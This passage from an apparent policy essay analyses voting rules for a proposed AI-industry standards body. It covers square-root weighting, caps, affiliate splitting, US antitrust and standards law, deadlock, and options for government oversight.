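For the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates of compute used at the end of 2025, square-root weights would have much the same effect as equal votes. OpenAI and Google DeepMind's combined share of the votes would fall from 54 to 47 percent, so the two could no longer pass a standard by simple majority on their own, though any three of the five developers could. If Anthropic's compute then quadrupled every year while the others' tripled, it would have 34 percent of the square-root votes at the end of 2030, just enough for a veto under a two-thirds quota. With proportional votes,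 it would have half. It would gain a majority of the square-root votes in 2035, about five years later than with proportional votes.

### Splitting into affiliates

Any rule that gives large members fewer votes per unit of compute rewards them for looking like several smaller ones. If A, with 35 percent of the weight, split into *k* equal companies, its total votes under the square-root rule would grow by a factor of √*k*. Splitting into four affiliates would raise its share of the votes from 30 to 46 percent, and splitting into six would give it a majority.

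A cap is even easier to escape. If A split its 35 percent equally between two affiliates, each would have 17.5 percent, well below a 30 percent limit, and A could again vote all 35 percent. Double majorities have the same weakness in their count of members. Suppose a standard needed more than half of the members and more than half of the weight. If A split into five, nothing could pass without it, because B, C and D would be only three of eight members.

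Proportional weights don't create this incentive, which is an advantage. The usual remedy is to treat all companies under common control as a single member, as ETSI and NERC do in different ways. This could still be hard to apply to some AI companies because many of them own parts of each other. If a 10 percent stake made two firms affiliates, Amazon, Google and Anthropic would count as one member, with one capped or square-root share between them. If the threshold were 25 percent, they would count as three. Anthropic would object strongly to the 10 percent threshold because Amazon and Google might then have a say in votes that its own leaders now control.

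The affiliate rule also has to cover companies that a member funds but doesn't own. A developer could help a friendly start-up train a model just above the entry threshold and promise it cheap computing afterwards. The body could require members to disclose such arrangements and let independent governors decide whether to combine two members' votes. That would be slow, and the governors would sometimes be wrong, but a test based only on ownership would miss these arrangements.

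### Legal limits on dominance

American standards policy already discourages control by a few companies. Circular A-119, issued by the White House budget office, tells federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies, where practical, instead of writing their own. Such a body has to be open and balanced, follow due process, offer appeals and seek consensus. Balance means many kinds of participants are involved and no single interest dominates.

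The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation that accredits standards developers, has a more precise test. For safety standards, it has traditionally expected no interest category, such as producers or users, to make up more than a third of the voting group. Its *Essential Requirements* also forbid dominance by any single organisation, defined as using superior strength or representation to prevent fair consideration of other views.

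A body in which only AI developers voted would fail the one-third test whatever weights it used, because all its voters would be producers. Twelve developers would need at least 24 voters from other groups. Giving a large developer extra votes would then make the dominance problem worse. The planned Authority could operate without meeting these criteria, but federal agencies would have less reason to adopt its standards.

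It would also lose some protection in court. The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 requires US courts to weigh the benefits of standards work against any harm to competition before ruling the work illegal. An organisation that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of starting the work can limit its liability to actual damages, instead of the usual triple damages. To qualify, it needs the same openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus. The protection doesn't cover agreements to fix prices or divide markets.

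The Act protects the organisation but not the companies that take part in it. It would therefore not have helped Allied Tube, which faced tripled damages for its own conduct as a member. A developer that used its votes to keep a rival's model off the market would be in a similar position, even if the standards body had followed every rule.

A court might also see an agreement to slow AI development as competitors agreeing to supply less. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public statements in support of a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. A recorded vote for a slowdown would be much clearer evidence of an agreement than those statements. Hassabis wants his standards body to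 be able to coordinate a slowdown if the danger becomes serious enough, so its votes could create this legal risk.

Congress could settle the antitrust question with an exemption, and both of Thomas's designs include one. FINRA can set common rules for thousands of competing brokers because federal law created its role and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Thomas suggests that, until Congress acts, the president use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for national defence, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. The founders plan to start without government oversight, so they would have neither protection.

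### Deadlock and refusal to join

High quotas make it harder for members to impose rules on one another, but they also make existing rules harder to change. Suppose 12 developers each have one vote and each independently has a 70 percent chance of supporting a strict new standard. The standard would pass 88 percent of the time if it needed a simple majority of seven votes, 72 percent if it needed eight and 49 percent if it needed nine. If no standard existed before, a failed vote would leave developers free to do as they liked.

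The double majority in the four-member example has this problem too. C and D, with only 35 percent of the weight, could block a safety test that A and B wanted. Two small developers might block a test because they couldn't afford it, and two developers of any size might block one because they were about to release a dangerous model.

A body could require only a simple majority to tighten a standard and two-thirds to weaken one. This would suit a body worried mainly about accidents. But it isn't always clear whether a proposal tightens or weakens a standard, for example if it replaces an expensive test with a cheaper one that may work better. Large developers could also use the lower threshold to pass costly requirements that hurt their smaller rivals.

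In electricity regulation, NERC's board can intervene under Section 321 of its Rules of Procedure if industry ballots fail to produce a standard that FERC has ordered. The board did this in August 2024 over a standard for how solar farms and batteries should behave during grid disturbances, and adopted the standard that October.

Thomas would give an AI supervisor stronger powers than FERC has. FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a subject but can't impose consequences if the response is inadequate, whereas the Securities and Exchange Commission can rewrite the rules of the bodies it supervises. Thomas's AI supervisor could set a deadline for a rule and write the rule itself if the members missed the deadline or did a poor job. Two developers that blocked a test would then risk having the government write its own version. The planned Authority has no supervisor, so a standard blocked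 there would not be replaced.

The largest developers may refuse to join under any rule that limits them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would give up their joint majority under square-root weights. A member with 55 percent of the compute would lose far more under a 30 percent cap. It could be bound by a standard that developers with only 45 percent of the compute supported, and a voluntary body couldn't stop it from resigning.

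Compulsory membership would solve this problem, but it requires a law. As a temporary substitute, Thomas suggests that the federal government buy AI only from developers that comply with standards the SRO has written and CAISI has approved. This would work best on companies that earn a lot from government contracts. He also proposes funding the SRO through a charge on companies that sell computing power, within limits set by Congress. A large developer could no longer threaten to withdraw its share of the budget, but it could still withhold its staff and models.

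Amodei favours a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to stop an unsafe model's release. Developers would have no votes in that agency to weight or cap. They would still lobby it, and Thomas argues that a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) at least makes the industry's influence formal and public.
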